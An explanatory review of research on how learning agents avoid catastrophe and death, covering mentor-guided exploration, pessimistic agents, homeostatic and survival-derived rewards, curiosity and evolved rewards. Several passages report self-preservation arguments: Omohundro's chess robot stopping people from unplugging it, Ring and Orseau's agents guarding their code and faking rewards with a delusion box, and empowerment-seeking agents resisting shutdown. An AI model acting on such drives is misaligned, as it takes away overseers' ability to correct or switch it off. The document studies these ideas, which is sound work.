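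Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for general computable environments. It asks its mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the result. The probability of asking goes to zero, and in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor would. They tested an approximation on a 10 × 10 grid where many squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, the approximation earned more reward on average than its mentor or the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked the mentor to act on about 7% of steps.

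Mentee is safe only while it explores, though. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still generalise badly and enter a trap that its mentor would have avoided.

### How much help is enough?

Plaut and colleagues aim to limit the chance of catastrophe over the agent's whole life, including while it is still learning. In their model, $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$. Multiplying these chances over all $T$ steps gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

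A small risk at every step is therefore unacceptable. An agent that takes a 0.001% risk of death a million times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving.

To learn anything about a situation it hasn't asked about, the agent must be able to rely on similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

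Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ is a constant. The inequality means that if the agent does in situation $x$ what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$, the added risk is small and at most proportional to the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

Even a perfectly safe mentor isn't enough in general if the agent seldom asks for help. The possible situations could divide into many small regions, each with its own correct action, and the agent would have to guess in most of them without any information. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long life the probability of catastrophe approaches one. The analysis therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that this class is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.

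With these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which makes errors rare. To limit the harm from the remaining errors, it also asks for help whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the number of queries is at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T$ if the situations stay within a bounded region.

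Both the chance of doing worse than the mentor and the share of steps with a query therefore go to zero as $T$ grows. But they do so very slowly when situations are complicated, as the leading terms for a million steps show (without constants and logarithms):

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Regret | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

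An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. Plaut and colleagues left open whether it could also earn high rewards while asking its mentor for help less and less often. A year later, they proved that it could, even when there are infinitely many states and some actions are irreversible. Regret in rewards and the number of queries are both roughly of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state but then acts separately, so an agent that gets trapped where all its options are equally bad still incurs regret.

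The paper acknowledges that this algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem. It also has to observe the complete state of the world, which a universal agent can't do.

### Fear of the unfamiliar

Universal agents have no ready-made measure of distance between situations, but they can be cautious by planning for the worst case among their most probable world-models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines the pessimistic agent mentioned earlier in connection with reward tampering. The agent takes its world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It lets a mentor act instead if that value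 is zero or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

If this agent thinks heaven is equally likely to be on the left or the right, it has to keep both worlds on its list. Each action leads to hell in one of them, so the worst case is always zero and the agent asks for help, whereas AIXI would pick a side.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually at least matches its mentor's while the probability of asking goes to zero. They also proved that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can make the agent so pessimistic that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it never causes the event for the first time, even if they can't define the event. This result is well suited to death, because an agent's own death is always unprecedented. It assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and the computation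 is intractable. Too much pessimism can also be a handicap. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which agents that always assumed the worst did more harm than good.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to produce such caution. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very negative reward, such as −100. Suppose the agent is earning 0.9 per step and considers a new plan that would bring either 1 or the worst possible reward at every step from then on. With a worst reward of 0, the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of that outcome is below 10%. With a worst reward of −100, the chance must be below about 0.1%.

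In familiar situations, long experience of good rewards makes the agent confident that −100 won't come. This confidence doesn't carry over to new situations, because if a short program can identify the present moment as new, such as the first time the agent goes outdoors, then another short program can match the whole past and give −100 from now on. The opposite possibility, that an untried action leads to very high rewards, drives asymptotically optimal agents to try everything.

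A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, with a probability of 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. The number of steps, among the first $T$, on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for any positive $\epsilon$. When acting for itself, the agent never triggers an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has triggered it before.

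Designers can get the same effect by assigning −100 to missing percepts, instead of AIXI's default of 0 for death. But the proofs assume that the real environment always sends another percept, so they cover death only when it is a recognisable event within the history, not when it ends the history.

These agents still need someone to show them what is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a cautious agent that has no mentor but may abstain from acting. The agent starts with a policy that already works well on familiar inputs, and it experiments only where an error can't be catastrophic. If every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to begin, and low regret is impossible. Abstaining must also be safe, and it isn't for a robot whose battery is running out.

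### Knowledge from outside

A single agent can learn to stay alive almost as well as its mentor, even in a world full of traps it has never fallen into. General assumptions are enough, such as that the mentor avoids traps or that similar situations carry similar risks. Potapov and colleagues were therefore wrong to think that only the evolution of many agents could optimise the survival function.

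But the agent can't safely derive these assumptions from its own experience. A mentor who will lead it into a trap at step 1,001 may look exactly like a good one for the first 1,000 steps, so somebody else has to vouch for the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude more generally that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee its safety on its own.

People face much the same problem. Cohen and colleagues compare their result to childhood, when parents try to make a child's surroundings safe enough that she could break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Her parents know about the danger of a broken neck from what has happened to other people.

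## Do pain, pleasure and curiosity make an agent that tries to survive?

A child who breaks her arm can learn from the pain without knowing anything about death. Designers can give an agent similar signals, which Potapov and colleagues call survival heuristics. Pain signals that we are getting closer to death, and pleasure that we are moving away from it. Unlike a value function with one value for "alive" and one for "dead", these signals change before the agent dies, and it can experience them many times.

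Other emotions and curiosity can serve the same purpose. An agent without built-in curiosity may discover that knowledge helps it survive, but it has to stay alive until then.

But maximising these signals doesn't always help an agent survive. A person, for example, sometimes has to endure pain or refuse a pleasure to stay alive. Potapov and colleagues think that pain and pleasure mislead us in these cases, and that only an abstract fear of death lets us overrule them.

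### Enduring pain without fearing death

An agent that plans ahead can often keep itself alive without fearing death. Imagine a damaged robot that is 20 steps from a charging station. Each step hurts, giving a reward of −1. If the robot lies still, it feels nothing until its battery runs out, and death is worth 0. Once recharged, it will feel pleasure worth 0.1 per step. A robot that looks forward to 1,000 such steps expects −20 + 100 = 80 from crawling to the station and 0 from lying still, so it endures the pain and crawls.

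A robot that looks only 100 steps ahead expects −20 + 10 = −10 from crawling, so it lies still and dies. An agent that valued survival itself would have crawled in both cases. So the mistake that worried Potapov and colleagues can happen, but it is rarer in far-sighted agents than in ones that just avoid whatever hurts.

They contrast such agents with natural intelligence, which they see as "one large survival heuristic" rather than something that maximises a given value function. This is doubtful if it means that animals aim at survival and not at signals. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) suggests that the brain estimates from taste how much a food will help the body, and explains overeating of very tasty food as an error in this estimate. A University of Oxford lecture handout cites the psychologist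 Daniel Berlyne, who noted in 1966 that animals sometimes investigate something new even when this is dangerous or they are hungry or thirsty.

"Tries to survive" better describes the whole animal seen from outside, since its drives, reflexes and fears together tend to keep it alive. But a robot with well-chosen pain sensors would fit that description too. The main difference is how well the signals suit the agent's environment, and natural selection had a very long time to adjust an animal's signals.

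### Keeping the body in balance

One way to choose better signals is to derive them from what a body needs. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce their drives. A drive measures how far the body's state is from its set point, such as a normal temperature. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) mentions an early attempt to use this idea in reinforcement learning, with a weighted sum of drives as the reward.

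Keramati and Gutkin instead reward the agent for changes in its drive. Let $h_i$ be the current level of the $i$-th thing that the body regulates, such as water or temperature, and $h_i^{*}$ its set point. For a complete internal state $H$, the drive is

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^{*}-h_i|^{n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls, $D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$. The designer chooses $m$ and $n$. With $n=4$, $m=2$ and a single variable, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. A robot whose battery should be at 60 then gets a reward of 300 for charging from 40 to 50, but only 100 for charging from 50 to 60. Charging from 60 to 70 brings −100. The same amount of electricity can therefore be very good or harmful depending on the robot's state, as food is for an animal.

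Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising the discounted sum of these rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. The discounting is essential because without it, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. For example, an agent whose drive goes from 10 to 0, stays there for two steps and returns to 10 collects a total reward of 0. So does an agent whose drive goes from 10 to 50, stays there equally long and returns to 10, though it may have nearly died. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first agent gets about 2.7 and the second about −10.8.

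An agent with such rewards can also endure discomfort for a later benefit. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of a fever, which moves the body away from its normal temperature but helps it fight an infection. An agent that minimises deviations over a long period will accept the fever if it shortens the illness enough.

An agent with a homeostatic reward can also learn to act before anything is wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals were given a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response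 from the homeostatic reward alone.

Yoshida and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides in advance what brings reward, whereas in their approach the rewards come from the agent's own body. But someone still has to choose the variables, the set points and the shape of the drive function. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that such parameters aren't arbitrary, because the agent's ability to function depends on them.

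This is a good reply to part of the 2012 argument. A robot's designer may know nothing about where the robot will operate and still know what voltage its circuits need. The designer doesn't have to tell the robot what a charging station looks like, since the robot can learn which objects raise its battery level.

Homeostatic rewards work best against slow deaths such as starvation. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* assumes a "vulnerable" body, which becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. That decline gives the agent plenty of warning. But a fully charged robot at the edge of a roof has no deviation to correct, and the fall may destroy it before any variable has time to change.

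### A reward derived from the chance of survival

In *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), Naoto Yoshida, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, objected that designers of survival agents had mostly written their reward functions by hand, with no guarantee that maximising them would lead to survival. He replaced the reward with a flag $A_t$, which is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 when it is dead, and made the goal to maximise the probability that the flag stays at 1 for $T$ steps.

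On a given path through the world, this probability is the product of the chances of surviving each step. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and reinforcement learning already knows how to maximise sums. This gives the reward

$$r_t = \log P(A_{t+1}=1 \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, including the agent's body. A safe state brings 0, a state with a 50% chance of death brings −0.69, and a state with a 99% chance of death brings −4.6. So the reward slopes downwards as danger increases, which the original alive-or-dead function doesn't do.

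The match with survival isn't perfect, because the agent averages the logarithms of the probabilities and not the probabilities themselves. Suppose plan A gives a 50% chance of survival. Under plan B, a coin toss decides whether the agent takes a path with no risk or one with a 10% chance of survival. Plan B gives a 55% chance overall, but its expected reward is −1.15 (half of log 0.1), which is lower than plan A's −0.69 (log 0.5). The agent therefore chooses plan A, even though it is more likely to die. Yoshida acknowledges that an agent maximising his reward maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. The bound is exact when the agent's choices fully determine its path, and looser when luck matters more.

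He tested the reward on a 3 × 3 grid that contained one food object and one poisonous object. The agent's battery lost one point per step and gained five from food. At battery level $E$, the chance of surviving a step was

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right)$$

and eating poison halved it. Taking the logarithm gives a penalty of $(E-60)^2/1000$, so in this example the reward derived from survival is a homeostatic penalty with a set point of 60. The agent didn't know at first which object was food. It learned to keep its battery near 60 and to avoid the poison, and its median survival time grew, while an agent that acted at random lasted no more than about 25 steps.

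Yoshida's agent had two advantages that Potapov and colleagues' single agent lacks. First, Yoshida assumes that either the body or the learning program has access to the chance of survival in every state, including how dangerous poison is. He suggests that evolution might supply this information. Second, the agent lived thousands of lives and kept what it had learned from one life to the next.

### Subtracting one from every reward

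The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so all of Yoshida's rewards are zero or negative. That could be a serious problem for a universal agent such as AIXI, which assigns death a value of 0.

Martin and colleagues proved that an agent which knows its environment avoids certain death, but their proof assumes that no reward is negative. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available, because any continued life is then worth less than death.

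| Reward per step | Value of ten more steps | Value of death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 | live |
| 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | −4 | 0 | die |

Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which plan is best if all plans are equally long, because it lowers the value of each by the same amount. But death makes a plan shorter, so the agent can avoid the remaining subtractions by dying. If a designer gives −1 for pain and 0 for its absence, an agent that expects any pain at all would do best to die at once, even though the designer may think of these rewards as a mild incentive to stay healthy.

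Designers can prevent this by adding an explicit death state to the agent's model and shifting that state's reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues note that the range of rewards otherwise controls the agent's tendency to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using this range as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became able to, before it could make itself much more intelligent. They admit that such an agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

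Yoshida's derivation avoids the problem because it adds up the penalties over all $T$ steps, including ones the agent might not live to see. If death ended the sum, taking poison could be worthwhile. Poison that kills half the time adds a penalty of 0.69 but removes, on average, half of the agent's future penalties, so the agent would benefit from taking it once those penalties exceed about 1.4. In the experiment, death did end the sum. But an agent that kept its battery within five points of 60 would face future penalties of at most 0.5 at the discount Yoshida used, which is too little to make poison worthwhile.

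### Survival as a means

An agent that receives positive rewards can have good reasons to stay alive even if its designers never thought about survival. AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argues this in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), using the example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects to win 1,000 more games, it has reason to give up as many as ten of those wins to remove a 1% risk of being unplugged.

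Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument, though some adults in his audiences angrily rejected it. The argument holds for an agent that plans far enough ahead and knows it can be switched off, even if the agent has no fear or concept of death.

There are exceptions besides negative rewards. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may destroy itself to make room for the stronger. An AI that aims to use as few resources as possible might also have little reason to continue. If an agent tries to survive only for the sake of another goal, it will stop trying when survival no longer helps it achieve that goal.

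Omohundro's argument weakens the complaint that an agent with survival heuristics is "motivated not to survive". Such an agent will usually try to survive so that it can keep collecting its signals. But it still has to learn what would kill it, and a goal such as winning chess games doesn't help it learn that.

### An agent built only to survive

Ring and Orseau, who introduced the delusion box, also asked what an agent would do if survival were its only goal. The agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it, but the code runs on an imaginary, infinitely fast computer. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each step on which its code is unchanged from the start, and 0 otherwise. This is Potapov and colleagues' two-valued survival function, with "alive" defined as having unchanged code.

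They argue that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is always safe. Action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. After some experience of this, the agent never takes action 0 again, since action 1 already gives it full utility. If action 0 became harmless after the last attempt, the agent would never find out. It could then miss information it needs to survive, such as where to go if action 1 stopped being safe.

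The agent can learn this lesson only because the environment restores its code. When the agent runs again, it finds the deletion in its history. If the environment deleted the code for good, there would be no agent left to learn. So the example doesn't show that a single agent can learn to avoid death from the experience of dying.

Ring and Orseau regard it as a defect that the agent stops exploring. Never stopping is probably worse, because Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that must keep exploring end up destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous worlds.

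A reward seeker can become a survival agent without anyone intending it. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the agent's code is either the original program, which makes the delusion box show a reward of 1, or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box show 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. It can still watch for threats because it replaces only the reward and leaves its other observations unchanged.

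A robot would spend its time guarding its code no matter what it was rewarded for, whether cleaning floors or playing chess. The argument applies to agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau find it reasonable to assume that learning agents would behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

Prediction seekers also need to protect their code to keep using the box, but they have a harder choice. To watch for threats, they have to look at the real world, where surprises cause prediction errors. If they watch only the box, they can't see threats coming.

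### An agent that wants only to know

Curiosity, the last of the survival heuristics, can also be a goal in its own right. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, wanted an agent that needs no teacher to supply rewards. This agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. In Ring and Orseau's version, the utility of a history $h$ is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

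where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that are consistent with $h$. The agent counts only the utility it will have a fixed number of steps from now, so it doesn't mind learning slowly at first.

Suppose eight equally probable programs remain. All eight predict a green light if the agent pulls the left lever. If it pulls the right one, four predict green and four predict red. Pulling right would eliminate half of the programs whichever light came on, while pulling left would eliminate none, so the agent pulls right, whereas a reward seeker would choose based on the reward it expected from each light.

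The delusion box is of little use to such an agent. If it programs the box to show zeros, every program that contains a box predicts zeros, so seeing them rules none of these programs out. In the earlier example, all worlds with a box had a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, and the true world had a weight of $2^{-1000}$. An agent that watches only its own zeros can never reduce the total weight of the remaining programs below $2^{-20}$, whereas one that observes the real world can approach $2^{-1000}$. In an interview, Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that the agent can't introduce new knowledge into its own environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought, without being sure, that this agent's utility function might be the only non-trivial one that an agent can't satisfy by faking.

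A knowledge seeker also faces no conflict between exploring and using what it has learned, since exploring is its whole task. For these reasons, Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. Their agent still protects its code, because it must keep choosing its actions intelligently to learn anything. But it doesn't become a mere survival agent, since staying intact isn't enough to make new discoveries.

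### Noise and traps

The 2011 agent was designed for deterministic worlds and treats noise as information, so it might stare forever at a television showing static, as Orseau told Muehlhauser. If the television shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at each step, every pattern gives the agent 8 bits of surprise, however long it has been watching. Pulling a lever to find out which of two equally likely worlds it is in gives it only 1 bit, and only once.

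Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this by measuring how much the agent's beliefs change. If $w(\nu \mid h)$ is its belief in environment $\nu$ before a percept and $w(\nu \mid h')$ its belief afterwards, the information gained is

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

The lever still gives 1 bit, because one belief rises from 1/2 to 1. The television's noise is equally likely in both worlds, so it doesn't change the beliefs and gives 0 bits.

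*AIXIjs* (2017) compares two agents that seek surprise with one that seeks information, in a simulated grid with a source of noise next to the starting square. The surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two definitions coincide in deterministic worlds. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds that both kinds of agent may fail to seek knowledge when some programs stop producing output, unless the designer normalises the probabilities so that they sum to one.

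Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids inescapable traps. In a trap, every action has the same result, so there is nothing left to learn. This gives a curious agent a reason to stay alive that does not depend on reward.

However, this applies only to traps that the agent recognises. If the agent thinks a drop is equally likely to be a trap or harmless, it would learn which by jumping and gain 1 bit of information, provided the trap still sends percepts. It will put off the jump as long as it expects to learn more elsewhere. But in a small world that it otherwise knows completely, this bit is all that is left to learn, so it jumps. An ordinary reward seeker could stay at the top forever without finding out.

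Designers also have to choose a kind of curiosity. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz et al., 2024) compared simulated agents with six internal rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain. The best reward depended strongly on the environment and on whether the aim was to explore it, model it accurately or visit all its states equally often. A combination of novelty and information gain always came close to the best result.

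### Is a curious agent safe?

In 2012 Potapov and colleagues thought it was "probably not so bad" to be curious for its own sake. A year later, Potapov and Rodionov listed curiosity among goals that only seem safe. Following Omohundro, they argued that a curious agent would also want more computers and other resources, and would protect whatever channel its rewards come through. They thought this could lead to human extinction.

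This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's argument. They ask whether the agent does what its utility function was meant to make it do, and the knowledge seeker does, whereas Potapov and Rodionov ask what happens to everyone else. Such an agent's interest in people gives it a reason to study them, but not to leave them unharmed. The worry about a reward channel applies less to a knowledge seeker, because it can't fake what it wants, but it would still benefit from more sensors, power and time.

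Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a stronger claim, that universal agents seek power even when it brings no additional reward. They define empowerment as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's next $k$ actions and the resulting history:

$$\max_{p}\; I\big(a_{t:t+k-1}\,;\,h_{<t+k} \mid h_{<t}\big)$$

Here $p$ ranges over ways of choosing the actions. The quantity measures, in bits, how well someone could infer the actions from their results. An agent in an open square whose four moves lead to four different places has 2 bits of empowerment over one step. It has 1 bit in a corridor with two directions, and 0 bits in a trap where every action has the same result.

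The proof concerns Self-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning through every possibility. Hayashi and Takahashi's version includes a penalty for the difference between the agent's predicted actions and the optimal ones. They show that "variational empowerment", an estimate of empowerment, equals the true value minus this difference. The difference shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so they conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment.

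This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The result shows that the estimate becomes accurate in whatever situation the agent is in, not that the agent moves to situations where empowerment is higher. The "heaven" of the earlier example, where every reward is 1 whatever the agent does, is a counterexample. If the observations never change either, the agent's empowerment is zero, but AIXI would still go there.

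Hayashi and Takahashi's informal argument is more convincing for agents whose designers add a bonus for empowerment to encourage exploration. They describe a choice between two regions with the same immediate reward, one of which offers more actions. A pure reward seeker might not care which it enters, but an agent with the bonus would choose the one that gives it more control. They warn that even an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity to seek the truth could come into conflict with people in this way. The bonus would make an agent avoid death, where its empowerment is zero, even without a reward for staying alive. It would also give the agent a reason to resist people who tried to restrict its options, including by switching it off.

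## How can a population find a value function that no single agent could?

So far, designers have chosen an agent's pain sensors, set points and curiosity bonuses, but these can evolve through selection instead. Potapov and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that only "evolution of many agents" could optimise the bare survival function. Learning from a mentor is an alternative, but a population can make use of deaths, from which the agents that die learn nothing.

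Suppose half of 2,048 agents are born with a taste for a red berry. In every generation, the berry kills half of the agents that like it before they reproduce. Each survivor leaves one child, which inherits its taste. After one generation, there are 512 berry eaters and 1,024 agents that don't eat the berry. After ten generations, there is on average one berry eater left, so the ratio of berry eaters to the rest has fallen from 1:1 to about 1:1,000. No individual has learned anything. Each agent kept the taste it was born with, and the survivors don't know what happened to the others.

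The arithmetic is the same as for the agent that grew bolder each time it survived a possibly lethal action, except that the odds of danger halved there, whereas the number of bold agents halves here. If the last line of berry eaters could pass on beliefs as well as tastes, its members would have good reason to think the berry harmless, because ten ancestors in a row had eaten it and lived.

Selection needs variation and inheritance. If all 2,048 agents had liked the berry, the population would have shrunk until a mutation produced a child that didn't.

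Evolution also favours reproduction, which isn't quite the same as survival. Suppose a second berry kills half of the agents that eat it, but the survivors have three children instead of one. Agents that eat it leave 1.5 children on average, and after ten generations they outnumber the others by about 58 to 1. So evolution optimises survival only if agents that live longer also leave more descendants, or if an experimenter chooses the parents by how long they lived.

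### Choosing a reward by the learner it produces

The berry eaters had fixed habits, but agents can also inherit a reward function and learn during their lives how to obtain the reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes choosing such a reward function as a search problem with two levels. On the outer level, a fitness function scores an agent's whole history. The agent learns only from its reward function, which may be quite different from the fitness function.

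A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into one formula. The optimal reward function for an agent $A$ is

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

Here $R_A$ is the set of reward functions the agent could use. To evaluate a reward function $r_A$ from this set, we draw an environment $E$ from the distribution $P(E)$ and let the agent spend its life there, learning from $r_A$. This produces a history $h$, which the fitness function $F$ scores. We repeat this for many environments, average the scores, and keep the reward function with the highest average.

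If $F$ counts the steps an agent lived, an early death lowers the average fitness of the reward function that led to it, even if nobody knows what killed the agent. Singh and his co-authors, however, measured fitness by food eaten in their experiments, and no agent died early.

Their first experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with walls, food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between environments but stayed the same for an agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating raised fitness by one. Drinking didn't raise it, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

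Many of these reward functions produced fitter agents than rewarding food alone did. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, so thirst lowered its reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst. But the penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that got too much reward for not being thirsty didn't eat often enough.

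The second experiment replaced food and water with two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat in the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still encouraged opening boxes, by reducing a hungry agent's penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 while a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the empty boxes and opening them. They had therefore already learned to open boxes when the food appeared, while agents with a purely food-based reward only began learning then.

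In the third, a bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. It could see a worm only when standing on the same square. After it ate one, the next worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward had two parts, one for having eaten and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. If the bird had last taken the same action in the same situation $c$ steps ago, the second part was $1 - 1/c$, which is 0 for immediate repetition and 0.9 after ten steps.

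| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on doing something not done recently | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Averaged over 200 environments, the bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a model based on the assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected food where it had eaten before and got stuck. The best reward kept the bird moving without correcting the model.

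### Why not reward fitness itself?

The search includes the reward function that equals fitness, so the best reward function can never do worse than that one. It can do better because agents have limits. In the experiment with boxes, the agents didn't live long enough to learn everything from food alone, and the bird had a bad model. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. For an agent that fully understands its world, the best utility function is the expected number of its descendants. For one that doesn't, it helps to value intermediate things such as eating and sex.

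Even AIXI, which has no limits on computation, can benefit from an evolved reward, because the reward can supply some of the information its prior lacks. The universal prior weighs environments by the length of their programs, not by how often agents end up in them. For example, if AIXI's prior gives a cliff only a one-in-a-million chance of being deadly, an inherited dislike of standing at the edge can still keep it alive. If the prior matched the distribution of environments AIXI might face, then AIXI with fitness as its reward would choose the policy with the highest expected fitness, and no other reward could improve on this.

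This is a good answer to the problem Potapov and colleagues raised. The agent doesn't need to predict a state it has never encountered, because its reward function reflects what happened to others.

Trying every reward function on a list becomes impractical as the list grows, so Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that computed the reward. In the world of food and water, these programs did better than the best reward function from the exhaustive search, partly because they could use values between those on that search's list. When Niekum added as many as four irrelevant variables, evolution still produced programs that ignored them, and it slowed down relatively little.

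### Evolving rewards without a judge

In these searches, a program compares scores and picks the winner, whereas natural selection works only through births and deaths. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already simulated something closer to natural selection in 1991, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, trees for shelter and predators to avoid. As *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, each agent inherited the starting weights of two neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that evaluated its situation. The agent learned to act in ways that led to better evaluations, but the evaluation network stayed as inherited, so evolution determined what the agent learned to pursue. Populations that combined learning with evolution tended to last longest.

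Singh and colleagues point out that, unlike in their own approach, Ackley and Littman evolved something closer to a forecast of how well things will go than to the primary reward on which the forecast is based.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, evolved the primary reward itself. Their agents are discs that move themselves around a walled arena and eat food by touching it. Each piece of food adds one unit of energy, and agents use energy both by moving and by staying alive, so they have to eat about once every 500 to 1,000 steps. At every step, an agent may die, which becomes more likely with age and as energy runs low, or have a child, which becomes more likely as energy rises.

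The reward that agent $i$ gets at step $t$ is

$$r_t^i = w_{\text{food}}^i\, n_t^i + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}^i\, |a_t^i|$$

where $n$ is the number of pieces of food it has just eaten and $|a|$ is how hard it pushes. A child inherits the two weights $w$ with small random changes, and they stay fixed for life. It doesn't inherit any of its parent's skill. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn to move and find food by reinforcement learning.

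The first 50 agents had weights close to zero, so they placed almost no value on food. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs, and mostly above 4. No one had programmed the simulation to treat eating as good. Agents that happened to value food learned to find it, lived longer and had more children.

The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if saving energy helps agents. In the other two it became strongly positive, so these agents got a reward for wasting energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this helps newborns, which have yet to find any food and would otherwise have little reason to start moving.

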